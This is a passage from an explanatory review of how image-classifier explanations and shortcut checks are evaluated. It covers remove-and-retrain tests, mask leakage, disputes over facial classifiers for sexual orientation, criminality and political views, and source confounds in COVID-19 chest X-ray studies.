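Here z is the signal, η is noise that all 16 numbers share, and ε is separate noise in each. The list a is zero except in its first four places, so only four of the 16 numbers contain the signal. The experimenters removed the other twelve first. The fixed model got worse quickly, while the retrained models did not get worse until the experimenters began removing the four that contain the signal.

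Treating the fixed model's decline as a false alarm is too harsh for this example. The twelve numbers contain no signal, but they do reveal the shared noise η, and a fitted linear model uses them to subtract it from the other four, so removing them damages the model. A model retrained without them can instead cancel the noise by comparing the four informative numbers with one another. The fixed-model test therefore correctly detects that the original model uses the twelve numbers, even though retraining shows that a classifier can do without them.

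If several regions carry the same information, accuracy after retraining may not drop until all of them are removed, just as masking one eye may have little effect while the other is visible. The benchmark's experimenters therefore remove pixels in stages and look for a sudden fall in accuracy. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the results partly reflect the structure of the data, regardless of the quality of the model or the explanation, and advises against ranking attribution methods by these scores alone.

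### When the shape of the mask gives the answer away

A retrained classifier can also learn from the mask. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give an example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. The task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution method marks the object, and the researcher removes the marked pixels. Every picture now has a hole on the left or the right, and a new classifier can answer correctly every time from the hole's position. Accuracy doesn't drop, so the object looks unimportant.

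Rong and colleagues separate the contributions with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If C is the label, M the mask and x′ the picture after filling, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side is the total information the filled picture contains about the label, which limits how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, which is what the researcher wants to measure. The second is the information the mask gives by itself. The third is the information the mask would still add for someone who already had the filled picture. If the hole is plainly visible, the third term is zero, so nothing offsets the second. If equally many objects are on the left and right, and the picture contains no other clue, the sum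 is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy even though every pixel of the object is hidden.

Their remedy, called ROAD (remove and debias), fills the hole with values estimated from the surrounding pixels plus some noise, so that a classifier can't easily detect the hole's outline. Rong and colleagues report that, with this correction, skipping the retraining changed the results little and cut the computation by up to 99 per cent. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes the same fault in masks filled with a fixed value. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) includes a ROAD test to limit leakage.

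Dawei Wang put the same rectangle on every photograph, so its outline carried no information about the label. A mask that followed each person's outline could preserve the length of the hair or the width of the jaw.

A later chapter of the same dissertation uses masks of this second kind. Software traced the person in each photograph, and the researchers widened the mask by 5 per cent of the picture's width to remove traces of the edge, then filled it by inpainting, which extends the surroundings into the gap. New classifiers could still predict gender from these pictures, with an AUC of up to 0.83 on a collection of celebrity photographs. Clothing and setting may account for much of that, but some of it could come from the shape of the inpainted area, because widening a silhouette by a fixed amount doesn't hide the difference between long and short hair. Covering every photograph with the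 same large shape would rule that out.

### The disputed data of the 2018 study

All these comparisons assume the 2018 figures are correct. In 2024, the statistician Andrew Gelman published a challenge to those figures, *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, on his blog. It came from an anonymous psychologist and a collaborator who had worked through several versions of the data and code that Wang and Kosinski had posted online.

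The critics' first complaint is about the users Wang and Kosinski removed to balance the groups. If that removal was random, repeating it should usually give numbers close to the published ones. The critics shuffled the data posted in 2022 five million times and ran the posted balancing procedure after each shuffle. The procedure kept between 3,994 and 4,110 gay men, but the article reports 3,947. It kept between 3,760 and 3,846 lesbians, but the article reports 3,441. In the version posted by February 2023, the procedure gave the same counts every time, but they still didn't match the article.

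The second complaint is more serious. The critics shuffled the 2023 data once, applied the balancing procedure and trained the classifier again. Every AUC was below 0.57, compared with the published 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women.

They conclude that somebody must have put the original data in order by hand. Gelman doubted that this was the only possible explanation, though he agreed that the procedure did not seem to match its description. He wrote that he had not looked at the raw data or tried to run the code. The post contains no reply from Wang or Kosinski.

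A note in the posted code offers a partial explanation. According to the note, the researchers removed some variables and added a little random noise to others, including age and the face embeddings, to protect the people in the photographs, so results might differ minimally from the article. Noise in the ages could change which users the balancing removes. A little noise is unlikely to lower the AUC from 0.81 to below 0.57, but a programming error could. For instance, if the code matches labels to embeddings by row number, shuffling one table without the other would attach the labels to the wrong faces, and any classifier's AUC would fall to about 0.5. Anyone checking the result independently would need to rule out such an error before drawing conclusions about the original data.

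The general finding that such classifiers beat guessing doesn't depend on the disputed data, because Leuner and Dawei Wang both obtained it with their own photographs. But neither came near 0.81 for men with a single photograph. The 2018 heat maps and composites depend much more on the disputed data, because they came from the classifier that Wang and Kosinski trained on it.

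## Identity photographs and the claim to recognise criminals

Wang and Kosinski took both of their groups from one dating website, whereas the engineers Wu and Zhang (2016) compared police-held portraits of Chinese men with portraits of other Chinese men from the internet. Their paper, *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, reported that a classifier could tell criminals from non-criminals with almost 90 per cent accuracy. After heavy criticism, they reissued it as *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, with a reply at the front.

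### Two collections of portraits

The collection held 1,856 portraits of men between 18 and 55, all without facial hair or scars. Wu and Zhang used a program to download 1,126 of the portraits from websites, and labelled the men in them non-criminals. These men's jobs ranged from waiter and taxi driver to doctor and professor, and about half had university degrees.

The other 730 men made up the criminal class. Police had published 330 of their portraits in notices for wanted suspects, and one city's police department provided the rest under a confidentiality agreement. Wu and Zhang stress that these were ordinary identity portraits, not mugshots. They describe the men as convicted, although police can look for a suspect before he is convicted. Their counts of 235 violent and 536 non-violent offenders also add up to 771, not 730.

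To make the pictures more comparable, Wu and Zhang cut out the face and upper neck, aligned the faces, shrank them to 80 by 80 pixels, and discarded the colour. They then gave every picture the same distribution of greys and smoothed away traces of file compression.

The researchers trained four kinds of classifier and tested them on held-out portraits. One was a convolutional network, which used the pixels. The other three used measurements of the picture, and in one version they used only facial landmarks.

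| Classifier | AUC | Accuracy from landmarks alone |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.954 | |
| Support vector machine | 0.930 | 83.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.884 | 79.2% |
| Logistic regression | 0.867 | 83.7% |

The network was right 89.5 per cent of the time. Always answering "non-criminal" would have been right 61 per cent of the time.

Wu and Zhang also gave the portraits random labels and retrained the classifiers. Accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took as evidence that the original classifiers had not just fitted chance patterns in a small collection. But shuffling the labels also breaks their link with the source of the portraits, so accuracy would also have fallen for a classifier that recognised only police portraits.

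### Equal averages and unequal spread

To find out which features separated the classes, Wu and Zhang ran a feature-selection program, which picked out the areas around the eye corners, the mouth and the groove above the upper lip. They then compared three measurements, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Measurement | Criminals, mean (variance) | Non-criminals, mean (variance) | AUC if both follow bell curves |
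|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature of the upper lip | 0.581 (0.0245) | 0.486 (0.0187) | 0.68 |
| Distance between the inner eye corners | 0.389 (0.0202) | 0.412 (0.0144) | 0.55 |
| Angle from the nose tip to the mouth corners | 0.296 (0.0185) | 0.386 (0.0130) | 0.69 |

The last column follows from the means and variances as AUC = Φ(difference in means / √(sum of variances)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The two mouth measurements separate the classes moderately well, while the eye distance barely separates them.

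Wu and Zhang write that the angle was 19.6 per cent smaller for criminals and the lip 23.4 per cent more curved, but their own means give 23.4 per cent for the angle and 19.6 per cent for the lip. Neither percentage measures the difference in actual angle or curvature, because the rescaling moved the zero point.

They also averaged the faces in each class by two methods, and with both, the average criminal and non-criminal faces looked almost the same. This puzzled them because the classifiers separated the same faces so well. They proposed that non-criminal faces lie close to a common average while criminal faces surround them at a greater distance, and called this a law of "normality" for non-criminal faces.

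Two groups can indeed have the same average and still be easy to separate. Take the width of the mouth, in millimetres, for four people in each of two imaginary groups:

| | Widths | Average | Distances from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 48, 49, 51, 52 | 50 | 2, 1, 1, 2 |
| Group B | 40, 44, 56, 60 | 50 | 10, 6, 6, 10 |

The average faces would have identical mouths. Ranking people by mouth width gives an AUC of 0.5, because half of group B have wider mouths than everyone in group A and half have narrower ones. But the rule "group B if the width is more than 4 millimetres from 50" classifies all eight people correctly, and a convolutional network can learn such a rule.

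To support their explanation, Wu and Zhang measured the distance between faces along chains of similar faces. The average distance was largest between two criminals, smaller between a criminal and a non-criminal, and smallest between two non-criminals. They also sorted the faces into clusters and found four types of criminal face and three types of non-criminal face.

Still, unequal spread probably isn't the main reason for the high accuracy. In the table of measurements, the criminals' variances are at most about 1.4 times those of the non-criminals. If the two groups had equal averages, one normally distributed measurement with that difference in spread would give an AUC of only 0.55. Five independent measurements of this kind would give about 0.64, and reaching 0.95 would take about a hundred. But Wu and Zhang found that four to six dimensions described their faces reasonably well.

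The logistic regression is stronger evidence that the average faces differed, even though Wu and Zhang couldn't see much difference between them. It uses a weighted sum of the landmark positions. If every position had the same average in both classes, the sum would too, and the regression could hardly have been right 83.7 per cent of the time.

Portraits taken with more varied cameras or expressions would also lie further apart, so a wider spread does not have to come from the men themselves.

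### Smiles, collars and the police files

Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, a case study from a course on misleading uses of data, attributes the difference in the mouths to smiling. Smiling spreads the corners of the mouth, which widens the angle at the nose, and it straightens the upper lip. The non-criminals had a wider angle and a straighter lip than the criminals. People choose a portrait for a company website to make a good impression, whereas few look their best in an identity photograph.

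The case study describes Wu and Zhang's average faces of criminals as frowning and those of non-criminals as smiling. It was based only on the published pictures, which included six portraits from the collection. A smile doesn't obviously explain the difference in the distance between the eyes, but that was by far the weakest of the three differences.

In *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) make a broader objection that doesn't depend on smiles. Every criminal's portrait came from the police and every non-criminal's from the internet, so any difference between the two sources predicts the label perfectly, and a neural network will use it. In *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov place the study in the history of physiognomy, the belief that faces reveal character, and regard such models as deeply flawed.

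In their reply, Wu and Zhang say they had controlled for smiles and sadness but not for subtler differences, such as whether a face was relaxed or strained. Their Chinese students and colleagues did not see smiles in the clustered faces, even when prompted, but did find the non-criminals more relaxed. Wu and Zhang thereby concede the main point, because a relaxed mouth is also an expression, and a man may well be more relaxed in front of his employer's photographer than at a government office.

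Critics had also noticed white-collared shirts on some of the men in the published samples. Wu and Zhang answer that they trained the classifiers on faces only, although the paper describes a crop that includes the upper neck, where the edge of a collar might show. They apologise for being unable to control for social and economic status, and expect that the classifiers would do worse with such controls.

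They confirm that the criminals' portraits were government-issued and that organisations such as law firms and estate agencies had taken most of the others for their websites. They cite a test in which they added random noise to the portraits to drown out any trace of the camera. The network's accuracy fell from 89.5 to 76.9 per cent. Noise can hide the fine-grained traces a camera leaves, but it doesn't remove differences in expression, framing or viewing distance. The fall could mean that the network had been using the camera traces, or that the noise had hidden details of the faces.

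#### What the label means

Even with matching photographs, convictions are an imperfect record of who commits crimes. The *Criminal machine learning* case study cites evidence that juries are more likely to convict unattractive defendants, so a classifier might learn what makes a man look guilty to a court. Wu and Zhang accept that relying on convictions without question was "a serious oversight".

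Bowyer and colleagues doubt that anyone could define the right label. They imagine five photographs of one man: before he has thought of a crime, after he has decided on it, after he has committed it, in prison, and after his release. To label the photographs, a developer must decide when the man's face became criminal.

Wu and Zhang also reply to the fear that police might use their classifier. They put the share of criminals in the Chinese population at 0.36 per cent. With 89 per cent of criminals and 7 per cent of other men testing positive, the chance that a man who tests positive is a criminal is

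0.89 × 0.0036 / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) = 0.044,

or about 4.4 per cent. The arithmetic is right, but the 89 and 7 per cent come from the collection with two sources. If the classifier mainly recognised the source, even 4.4 per cent would be too high for men photographed in the same way.

### How to expose a difference between the sources

The simplest check is to train a new classifier only on strips of wall cut from beside the heads in the uncropped portraits. If it can predict the label, the sources of the photographs differ. This would not prove that Wu and Zhang's classifier used the difference, because they had removed the backgrounds. If the new classifier can't predict the label, the sources may still differ, since two photographers can use the same grey wall but give different instructions about smiling.

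A similarly crude check exposed a flaw in research on family resemblance. Researchers widely used one collection of paired images of relatives to test whether software could recognise kinship. Bowyer and colleagues report that López and colleagues noticed that both faces in each pair came from the same original photograph. Comparing colour alone, without analysing the faces, beat several published methods.

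A stronger check exchanges the sources between the classes. Wu and Zhang's design has two empty cells:

| | Portrait from a website | Portrait from the police |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled non-criminal | 1,126 | none |
| Labelled criminal | none | 730 |

A researcher could fill the empty cells and test the original classifier on those portraits alone. Its AUC should stay near 0.95 if it responds only to the men's faces, but drop to about 0.05 if it responds only to the source, because it will then give the high scores to the wrong men. The necessary pictures probably exist, since the men on the websites should have similar portraits if the police ones really were ordinary identity photographs.

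Wu and Zhang could have run a partial version of this test without any new pictures, because their criminal class already combined two sources. They could have trained a classifier to tell the 330 wanted notices from the 400 portraits in the city's files. Success would have shown that a classifier could detect the source of a picture even when the label was the same. They did try to separate the criminals into two groups, but they formed the groups at random, so each group contained pictures from both sources.

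Bowyer and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell police mugshots from faces in a research collection called Labeled Faces in the Wild. They used 1,721 pictures of each kind and described each picture by the directions of the edges in small cells. After training on 60 per cent of the pictures, the classifier told the two collections apart in the remaining 40 per cent with 95.86 per cent accuracy. They then gave it 689 portraits from another research collection, FERET, in which they expected hardly any convicted criminals. It classified 63 per cent of them as criminal. Testing on the held-out pictures did not reveal this problem because they came from the same two sources as the training pictures.

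The best remedy is a new sample in which both classes come from one source. For researchers who still want to pursue the idea, Bowyer and colleagues suggest using identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or pairs of similar-looking people cropped from the same group photograph. They would also withhold the test pictures from the researchers, so that nobody could adjust a method until it happened to succeed.

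Controlling how photographs are taken can make a large difference to how accurately people judge faces. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* describes an experiment in which people guessed social class correctly about 57 per cent of the time from dating-site pictures, but 51.5 per cent of the time from pictures taken under standard conditions. For criminality, Bowyer and colleagues cite a Cornell study that used photographs from a single source, in which human judges did only slightly better than chance. Even with controlled photographs, a better-than-chance result could reflect poverty or the prejudices of courts.

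#### Why a heat map would not help

A heat map centred on the face would not show whether the classifier was using the men's features or differences between the sources of the photographs. The maps of the dating photographs were limited for the same reasons. If the map marked the mouth in red, the classifier could be using the shape of the men's lips or a smile that only the website photographers had asked for.

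Masking small squares would also miss traces of a photograph's source that cover the whole crop, such as sharpness or compression. Chest X-rays present the same problem, because a classifier can use signs of which hospital took the picture. To find out whether a classifier uses the source, a researcher has to change the source, which masking does not do.

### Later studies and retractions

In 2020, Hashemi and Hall reported 97 per cent accuracy in classifying faces as "criminal" or not, using 5,000 images of each class. Bowyer and colleagues found four differences between the classes that matched the label in every picture. All the "criminal" images came from one collection of mugshots, and the others came from five research collections. The mugshots were photographs of prints, taken with one model of camera, while the others were photographs of live people. The mugshots were saved in a file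 format that keeps all the detail, while the format used for the others loses some. The mugshots were also originally grey, whereas Hashemi and Hall had converted the others from colour.

A mugshot also records an arrest, not a conviction. Hashemi and Hall had mentioned the different conditions and thought these might have "slightly contributed" to the result.

Hashemi and Hall withdrew the article the same year for a different reason. They had not sought approval from their ethics committee before using people's biometric data (*Retraction Note*, 2020). The retraction does not correct the 97 per cent figure, so a reader who learns only about the missing approval might still believe it.

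In a press release about another study of 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University claimed 80 per cent accuracy "with no racial bias" and said the paper would appear in a Springer Nature book. A coalition of AI researchers protested in an open letter to the publisher, as Hao reports in *AI researchers say scientific publishers help perpetuate racist algorithms*. Springer then announced that it would not publish the paper, and the university took down the press release, according to MyJoyOnline's *Facial recognition to predict criminals sparks row over AI bias*. The same article cites a report that the paper had failed peer review.

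Researchers have used this design again since these cases. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Neural Networks for Criminal Propensity Detection*, Alshahrani, Albarakati and colleagues (2024) compared photographs of prisoners in Illinois with faces from a separate research collection and reported an accuracy of 0.93. They warn that networks can pick up false associations, and propose cutting the faces into regions such as the nose, mouth and ears to address this. Cropping can't remove a difference in source, because a crop of a nose comes from the same camera as the rest of the picture. They also cite Bowyer and colleagues as having demonstrated the potential of such systems, but Bowyer and colleagues argued the opposite.

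Companies make similar promises. The Saturday Evening Post's *Face Value* (2025) describes start-ups that offer to identify terrorists and criminals by their faces. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense* describes its writer's test of a less sinister product, an app that infers character from a selfie and matches it to an animal. The app classified him as a bear when his expression was neutral, and as a horse when he smiled in a second picture with the same clothes, background and light.

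## Political orientation in photographs taken under fixed conditions

If differences between photographs might explain a classifier's success, a researcher can take all the photographs under the same conditions. Three studies of political orientation show what this adds to checks made on existing pictures. One used pictures people had posted of themselves, another used election portraits, and the most recent photographed its participants in a laboratory.

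### A million profile pictures

Kosinski (2021), in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, used Facebook and dating-website profile pictures of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom who had stated their political views. VGGFace2, a face-recognition network, turned each picture into an embedding. A logistic regression on the embeddings separated liberals from conservatives with an AUC of 0.72 for American users of the dating website and 0.73 for Facebook users. The AUC fell by an average of 0.035 when Kosinski compared only pairs of people of the same age, gender and ethnicity.

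He also had software estimate some visible features of the Facebook pictures and trained classifiers on those estimates alone:

| Information | AUC |
|---|---|
| Direction of the head | 0.58 |
| Emotional expression | 0.57 |
| Facial hair or glasses | 0.51–0.52 |
| All of these together | 0.59 |
| Face embedding | 0.73 |

Liberals tended to face the camera more directly, and they showed more surprise and less disgust. The classifier reached 71 per cent accuracy on matched pairs of Facebook users by using the whole embedding. UnHerd's *Why hot people are Right-wing* (2026) wrongly attributes that accuracy to cues such as head pose and expression.

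The gap between 0.59 and 0.73 may not come from anatomy. The software's estimates of pose and expression correlated with human ratings at only 0.72 on average, and measurement error usually makes a feature look less predictive than it is. The list also left out lighting and make-up. Kosinski accepts that better measurements of more such features might explain the whole result, and he suggests standardised photographs as the next step.

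### Danish candidates and their collars

In *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023) also had no control over how the photographs were taken. They studied about 3,300 portraits that candidates in the 2017 Danish local elections had supplied to the national broadcaster. They cropped and straightened the faces and removed the colour, because red stands for the left in Denmark and blue for the right. They then retrained an existing image network to predict whether a candidate's party was left- or right-wing, with separate versions for men and women.

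To see what the network used, the researchers made heat maps with Grad-CAM, which marks where the network's internal feature maps that favour a class are active. It does not mask any part of the picture. The women's map highlighted almost only the face, but the men's map also highlighted shirt collars. After the researchers cropped the men's portraits more tightly and retrained the network, its accuracy for men fell from 65 to 61 per cent, the same as for women.

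The heat map was useful here because it revealed an unwanted cue, the collar, which the researchers could crop out. How much the collar contributed is uncertain, however. The test set held about 15 per cent of the portraits, fewer than 500 for both genders together, so chance could easily move an accuracy of 61 per cent by four percentage points.

The network's scores were also related to facial expression. Rasmussen and colleagues averaged the 20 most extreme portraits at each end of the ranking, and the right-wing composites looked happier for both genders. Software ratings of happiness correlated with the network's right-wing score at 0.17 for men and 0.15 for women. Attractiveness correlated with the score at 0.11 for women, but not reliably for men.

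Like composites, these correlations don't show whether the network used a cue or whether the cue only appeared alongside one it used. The confidence intervals are also too narrow for the small test set, so the calculation probably included portraits from the training set. If the network had partly memorised those portraits' labels, and happier candidates were more often right-wing, its scores would correlate with happiness even if it had not used smiles as a cue.

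The attractiveness ratings were rough. They came from a second network whose typical error, about 0.6 on the 0-to-4 scale, was more than twice the spread of its ratings among the candidates. The analysis could therefore have missed a stronger link with attractiveness.

The researchers measured masculinity by dividing the width of the face by its height, and this ratio had almost no correlation with the men's predicted politics. But the ratio may not measure masculinity, in which case the result is little evidence about masculine features. In the laboratory photographs described below, its correlation with gender was only −0.03. Petrova (2026), in *A popular facial metric for predicting male aggression fails a major test*, likewise reports that a facial ratio popular in research on male dominance did not differ between men and women.

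Politicians are also an unusual group because parties and voters choose them partly by their looks. Schuessler, Lindholm and Hjorth (2025), in *Facial Finetuning*, used image networks to study how the appearance of several thousand Danish politicians predicts their success. If right-wing voters reward attractive candidates more than left-wing voters do, the two sides' politicians will look different even if their voters don't. Rasmussen and colleagues chose local candidates partly to limit this problem, since few of them have had to compete hard for a place on the ballot. When they tried the same networks on members of the Danish parliament, accuracy was 61 per cent for women and 57 per cent for men.

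### A black T-shirt and a headband

For *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) photographed 591 participants, recruited at a private American university, under fixed conditions. The participants wore the same kind of black T-shirt, took off their jewellery, shaved off any facial hair, and wiped their faces until a fresh wipe came away clean. A headband held back their hair. They sat upright against a neutral background, four and a half feet from a camera at eye level, and breathed out slowly to relax their faces. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis chose the best picture of each person.

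The participants also answered five questions about their politics, which gave each of them a score from conservative to liberal. The researchers turned the pictures into embeddings with VGGFace2 and predicted each person's score using a linear regression trained on everyone else.

| Used for the prediction | Correlation with the political score |
|---|---|
| Age, gender and ethnicity | 0.23 |
| Face | 0.21 |
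| Face, predicting only what age, gender and ethnicity leave unexplained | 0.22 |
| Face, age, gender and ethnicity | 0.31 |

The correlation of 0.22 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.30, so the link is unlikely to be due to chance. But the link is weak. Guessing the average for everyone gives a typical error of 1 standard deviation, and using the face reduced that to 0.976.

The article reports almost the same figure, 0.21, for human judges, but this comparison favors the judges. A single judge's rating had a correlation of 0.02 with the person's politics. The researchers then averaged between 2 and 15 ratings per face, and the highest correlation, 0.21, came from averaging 11 ratings per face on only 145 faces, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.36. With 13 ratings per face, on 59 faces, the correlation was 0.02 again.

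Kosinski and colleagues also repeated the masking test of the 2018 study, with the same squares of 7 by 7 pixels. The sensitive areas were the eyes and eyebrows, the bridge of the nose, the groove above the upper lip and the corners of the mouth. Hair and background had almost no effect. For the dating photographs, a map of sensitive areas was the main evidence that the classifier did not rely on the background. Here the map confirms that the headband and the plain wall had removed hair and background as cues, which is much easier to show with a map.

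The article describes masking a square in all the pictures and rerunning the prediction procedure, which may have included refitting the regression. If it did, the map is harder to interpret, because the regression kept only 46 of the 256 numbers in each embedding, and a small change in the pictures could make it keep a different set. The predictions would then shift even if the masked square contained no information about politics.

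### What each control rules out

| Control | Explanation it removes | Explanation it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera at eye level | a camera held high, low or close | a slight nod of the head |
| Shaving, face wipes, headband, no jewellery | beards, make-up, hairstyles | shaped eyebrows, skin care, a tan |
| Instructions to relax the face | a smile put on for the camera | habitual expression and the lines it leaves |
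| Same T-shirt and background | collars, rooms, scenery | posture |
| Adjustment for age, gender and ethnicity | differences in the average politics of these groups | weight, ancestry within a broad ethnic group |
| Testing on people left out of training | memorised faces | chance, or a pattern peculiar to these students |

Eyebrows are the most obvious gap in the grooming controls. They were among the sensitive areas on the map, and a headband doesn't control for plucking.

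The researchers checked some of the remaining explanations. The colours of the cheeks and pupils did not predict political orientation (the correlation was 0.02). This is an improvement on the dating photographs, where even the average colour of the picture slightly predicted the label. Software ratings of six emotions did not predict orientation either, so a visible smile or frown is unlikely to be the cue, but such software may miss the small signs that years of smiling leave in a resting face. Kosinski and colleagues cite research suggesting that liberals smile more intensely than conservatives and that smiling affects wrinkles. Among the Danish candidates, however, the right-wing faces looked happier, so the direction of this cue may depend on who is posing and for whom.

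The check on weight does not rule it out as an explanation. The researchers calculated the body mass index of the 274 white participants who had reported their height and weight. Adding it to the predictions from the face did not improve them, but it should make no difference if the embedding already reflects how heavy a person is. To rule out weight, the researchers would have to predict only the part of the political score that weight does not explain, as they did for age and gender.

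The study's only measure of ethnicity was whether three assistants had all judged the person to be "Caucasian". Restricting the analysis to participants who were judged so gave similar results. However, that group would include people of both Italian and Norwegian descent, and if their politics differed, any facial differences between them would help the prediction. Age is less of a worry, because most participants were about 20 and age had almost no correlation with politics in this sample.

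Kosinski and colleagues describe three ways that even a stable facial feature could be linked to politics. People may treat someone with a large jaw as dominant until he becomes so. Another factor, such as genes or upbringing, may affect both the face and the politics. Or a person's way of life may change the face through diet, sun or alcohol. Photographing everyone in the same way can't distinguish between these explanations, because the face already has its shape when the photograph is taken.

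### A slight nod of the head

The researchers also looked for a feature that people could recognise. They compared the average faces of the most liberal and most conservative quarters of the white participants, and saw that the liberals had smaller lower faces. Across all the white participants, the height of the lower face divided by the distance between the pupils correlated with liberal views at −0.14.

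*The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* offers a simpler explanation, that the liberals had tilted their heads slightly forward. This moves the lips and nose down in the picture and makes the chin look smaller. Participants had instructions to keep the chin at 90 degrees to the body, but the critics doubt that the average 19-year-old can do that accurately. They recommend a bite bar, which holds the jaw still and keeps the mouth the same in every picture. They add that even with a bite bar, a classifier's accuracy would not justify inferring a biological mechanism.

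The objection is right about a gap in the controls. The photographer checked that both ears looked the same size, and the researchers later averaged each embedding with that of a mirrored copy. Both steps deal with heads turned to the left or right. Neither corrects for a head tilted up or down, because mirroring a photograph doesn't change that tilt.

A rough calculation shows how much nodding the explanation needs. The ratio had an average of 1.02 and a standard deviation of 0.09. If both measures follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.14 puts the most liberal and most conservative quarters about 0.36 standard deviations apart, or 3 per cent of the average. Suppose the line from the nose to the chin slopes back by 15 degrees. Tilting the head forward by an angle θ then multiplies its height in the picture by

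cos(15° + θ) / cos 15°.

Making the lower face look 3 per cent smaller requires tilting the head by 5 to 6 degrees. That is a large average difference between two groups given the same instructions, so tilt probably explains only part of the smaller lower faces. Tilt also changes how the eyebrows and nostrils look, so it could have contributed to the prediction in other ways. The lower face alone predicted politics with a correlation of 0.11, half that of the embedding, so most of what the model used remains unidentified.

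Kosinski and colleagues concede that head orientation might have played some role, but they expect that role to be small because orientation was only weakly associated with politics in the 2021 pictures. Researchers could test this directly by photographing a few people at several known angles and running the trained model on the pictures. If a 3-degree nod changed the predicted score as much as the typical difference between liberals and conservatives, the critics would have a strong case.

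### Comparing 0.72, 61 per cent and 0.22

The three studies report an AUC, an accuracy and a correlation, so their headline numbers can't be compared directly. Bell curves allow a rough conversion:

| Photographs | Reported result | Approximate AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Self-posted, pairs matched for age, gender and ethnicity | AUC of 0.65 to 0.71 | 0.65 to 0.71 |
| Danish candidates, tightly cropped for men | accuracy of 61% | 0.65 |
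| Laboratory | correlation of 0.22 | 0.60 or 0.66 |

The Danish conversion assumes equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing candidates. Rasmussen and colleagues compare their accuracy with the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss, but if 55 per cent of the candidates had been left-wing, always answering "left" would have been correct 55 per cent of the time.

The laboratory result has two values because the AUC depends on who is in the comparison. A correlation of 0.22 would give an AUC of about 0.60 if the participants were split at the middle of the political scale, and about 0.66 if only the most liberal quarter were compared with the most conservative quarter. The 2021 study is closer to the second case because it left out dating website users who were centrists or didn't know their orientation, and kept only Facebook users whose stated views matched their answers to two questions about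 how they voted.

Self-presentation may therefore not account for the whole drop from 0.72 to 0.60. The laboratory model was also trained on only 590 people in each round, compared with hundreds of thousands for the 2021 classifier, and the laboratory participants were younger and mostly liberal.

Kosinski and colleagues also tested a model trained on laboratory photographs on official portraits of 3,401 American, British and Canadian politicians. Its predictions correlated with party at 0.13 (an AUC of about 0.57). The laboratory photographs showed no beards, smiles or collars, so the model could hardly have learned to use them. This result is therefore the best evidence that the model had found something beyond chance patterns in one sample. Voters could still have contributed to the correlation, if they prefer politicians whose appearance fits their party.

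To measure how much self-presentation adds, a researcher would need two pictures of each person, one from a social media profile and one from the laboratory. Training one classifier on each set would keep the people, the labels and the sample size the same, so only the photographs would differ.

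## Chest X-rays: cues outside the lungs and cues with no location

Pneumonia and COVID-19 show mainly in the lungs, so researchers know in advance which part of a chest X-ray a classifier should use. They have no such knowledge about faces when a classifier predicts politics or sexual orientation. If a classifier can still identify COVID-19 scans after a researcher hides the lungs, it must be using something else. Masking has exposed several shortcuts of this kind, but it has helped much less in explaining how classifiers can predict a patient's race from an X-ray.

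### A black square over the lungs

In the first months of the pandemic, several teams reported classifiers that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with accuracies of 92 to 98 per cent. Most took their COVID-19 X-rays from one online repository, where doctors around the world had uploaded images, and their other X-rays from older collections. An X-ray's source therefore largely predicted its label, as with Wu and Zhang's portraits.

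Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested whether a network could recognise which collection a chest X-ray came from with the lungs covered. They used the COVID-19 repository, which then held 144 frontal scans, and three older collections: one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), CheXpert, and one of children's scans. They scaled each scan so that its shorter side measured 360 pixels and painted a black square, up to 300 pixels wide, over the centre. The largest square covers 69 per cent of a square scan. They then retrained AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, to name the collection each masked scan came from. As far as the records allowed, they kept all scans from the same doctor in either the training set or the test set.

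| Pair of collections | AUC, 300-pixel square | AUC, 240-pixel square, contrast and proportions evened out |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 and NIH | 0.928 | 0.921 |
| COVID-19 and CheXpert | 0.987 | 0.957 |
| COVID-19 and children | 0.993 | 0.974 |
| NIH and CheXpert | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| NIH and children | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| CheXpert and children | 0.999 | 0.991 |

For comparison, Maguolo and Nanni cite an AUC of 0.76 for telling pneumonia from healthy lungs on complete scans.

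The last column addresses a problem with the mask, whose shape can reveal a scan's original proportions. AlexNet takes square pictures, and squeezing an oblong scan into a square also squeezes the black patch. Maguolo and Nanni therefore cropped the scans until they were nearly square, and also evened out their contrast. The AUCs hardly changed, so the network had other cues.

Some of those cues may be anatomical, since children have smaller bodies than adults and the margin of a scan shows the shoulders and neck. Such cues would still be a problem for the COVID-19 studies, because neither being an adult nor the make of the scanner is a sign of COVID-19. Because this test involved retraining, it shows only that the published classifiers could have scored very well without the lungs, not that they ignored them.

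Maguolo and Nanni also looked for a fairer test. With the centre still black, they trained the network to separate COVID-19 scans from the rest, but kept one of the older collections out of training and used it only in the test. A fair protocol should give an AUC of about 0.5, because the lungs are missing. The AUC was 0.68 with the NIH scans held out, 0.62 with CheXpert, and 0.36 with the children's scans.

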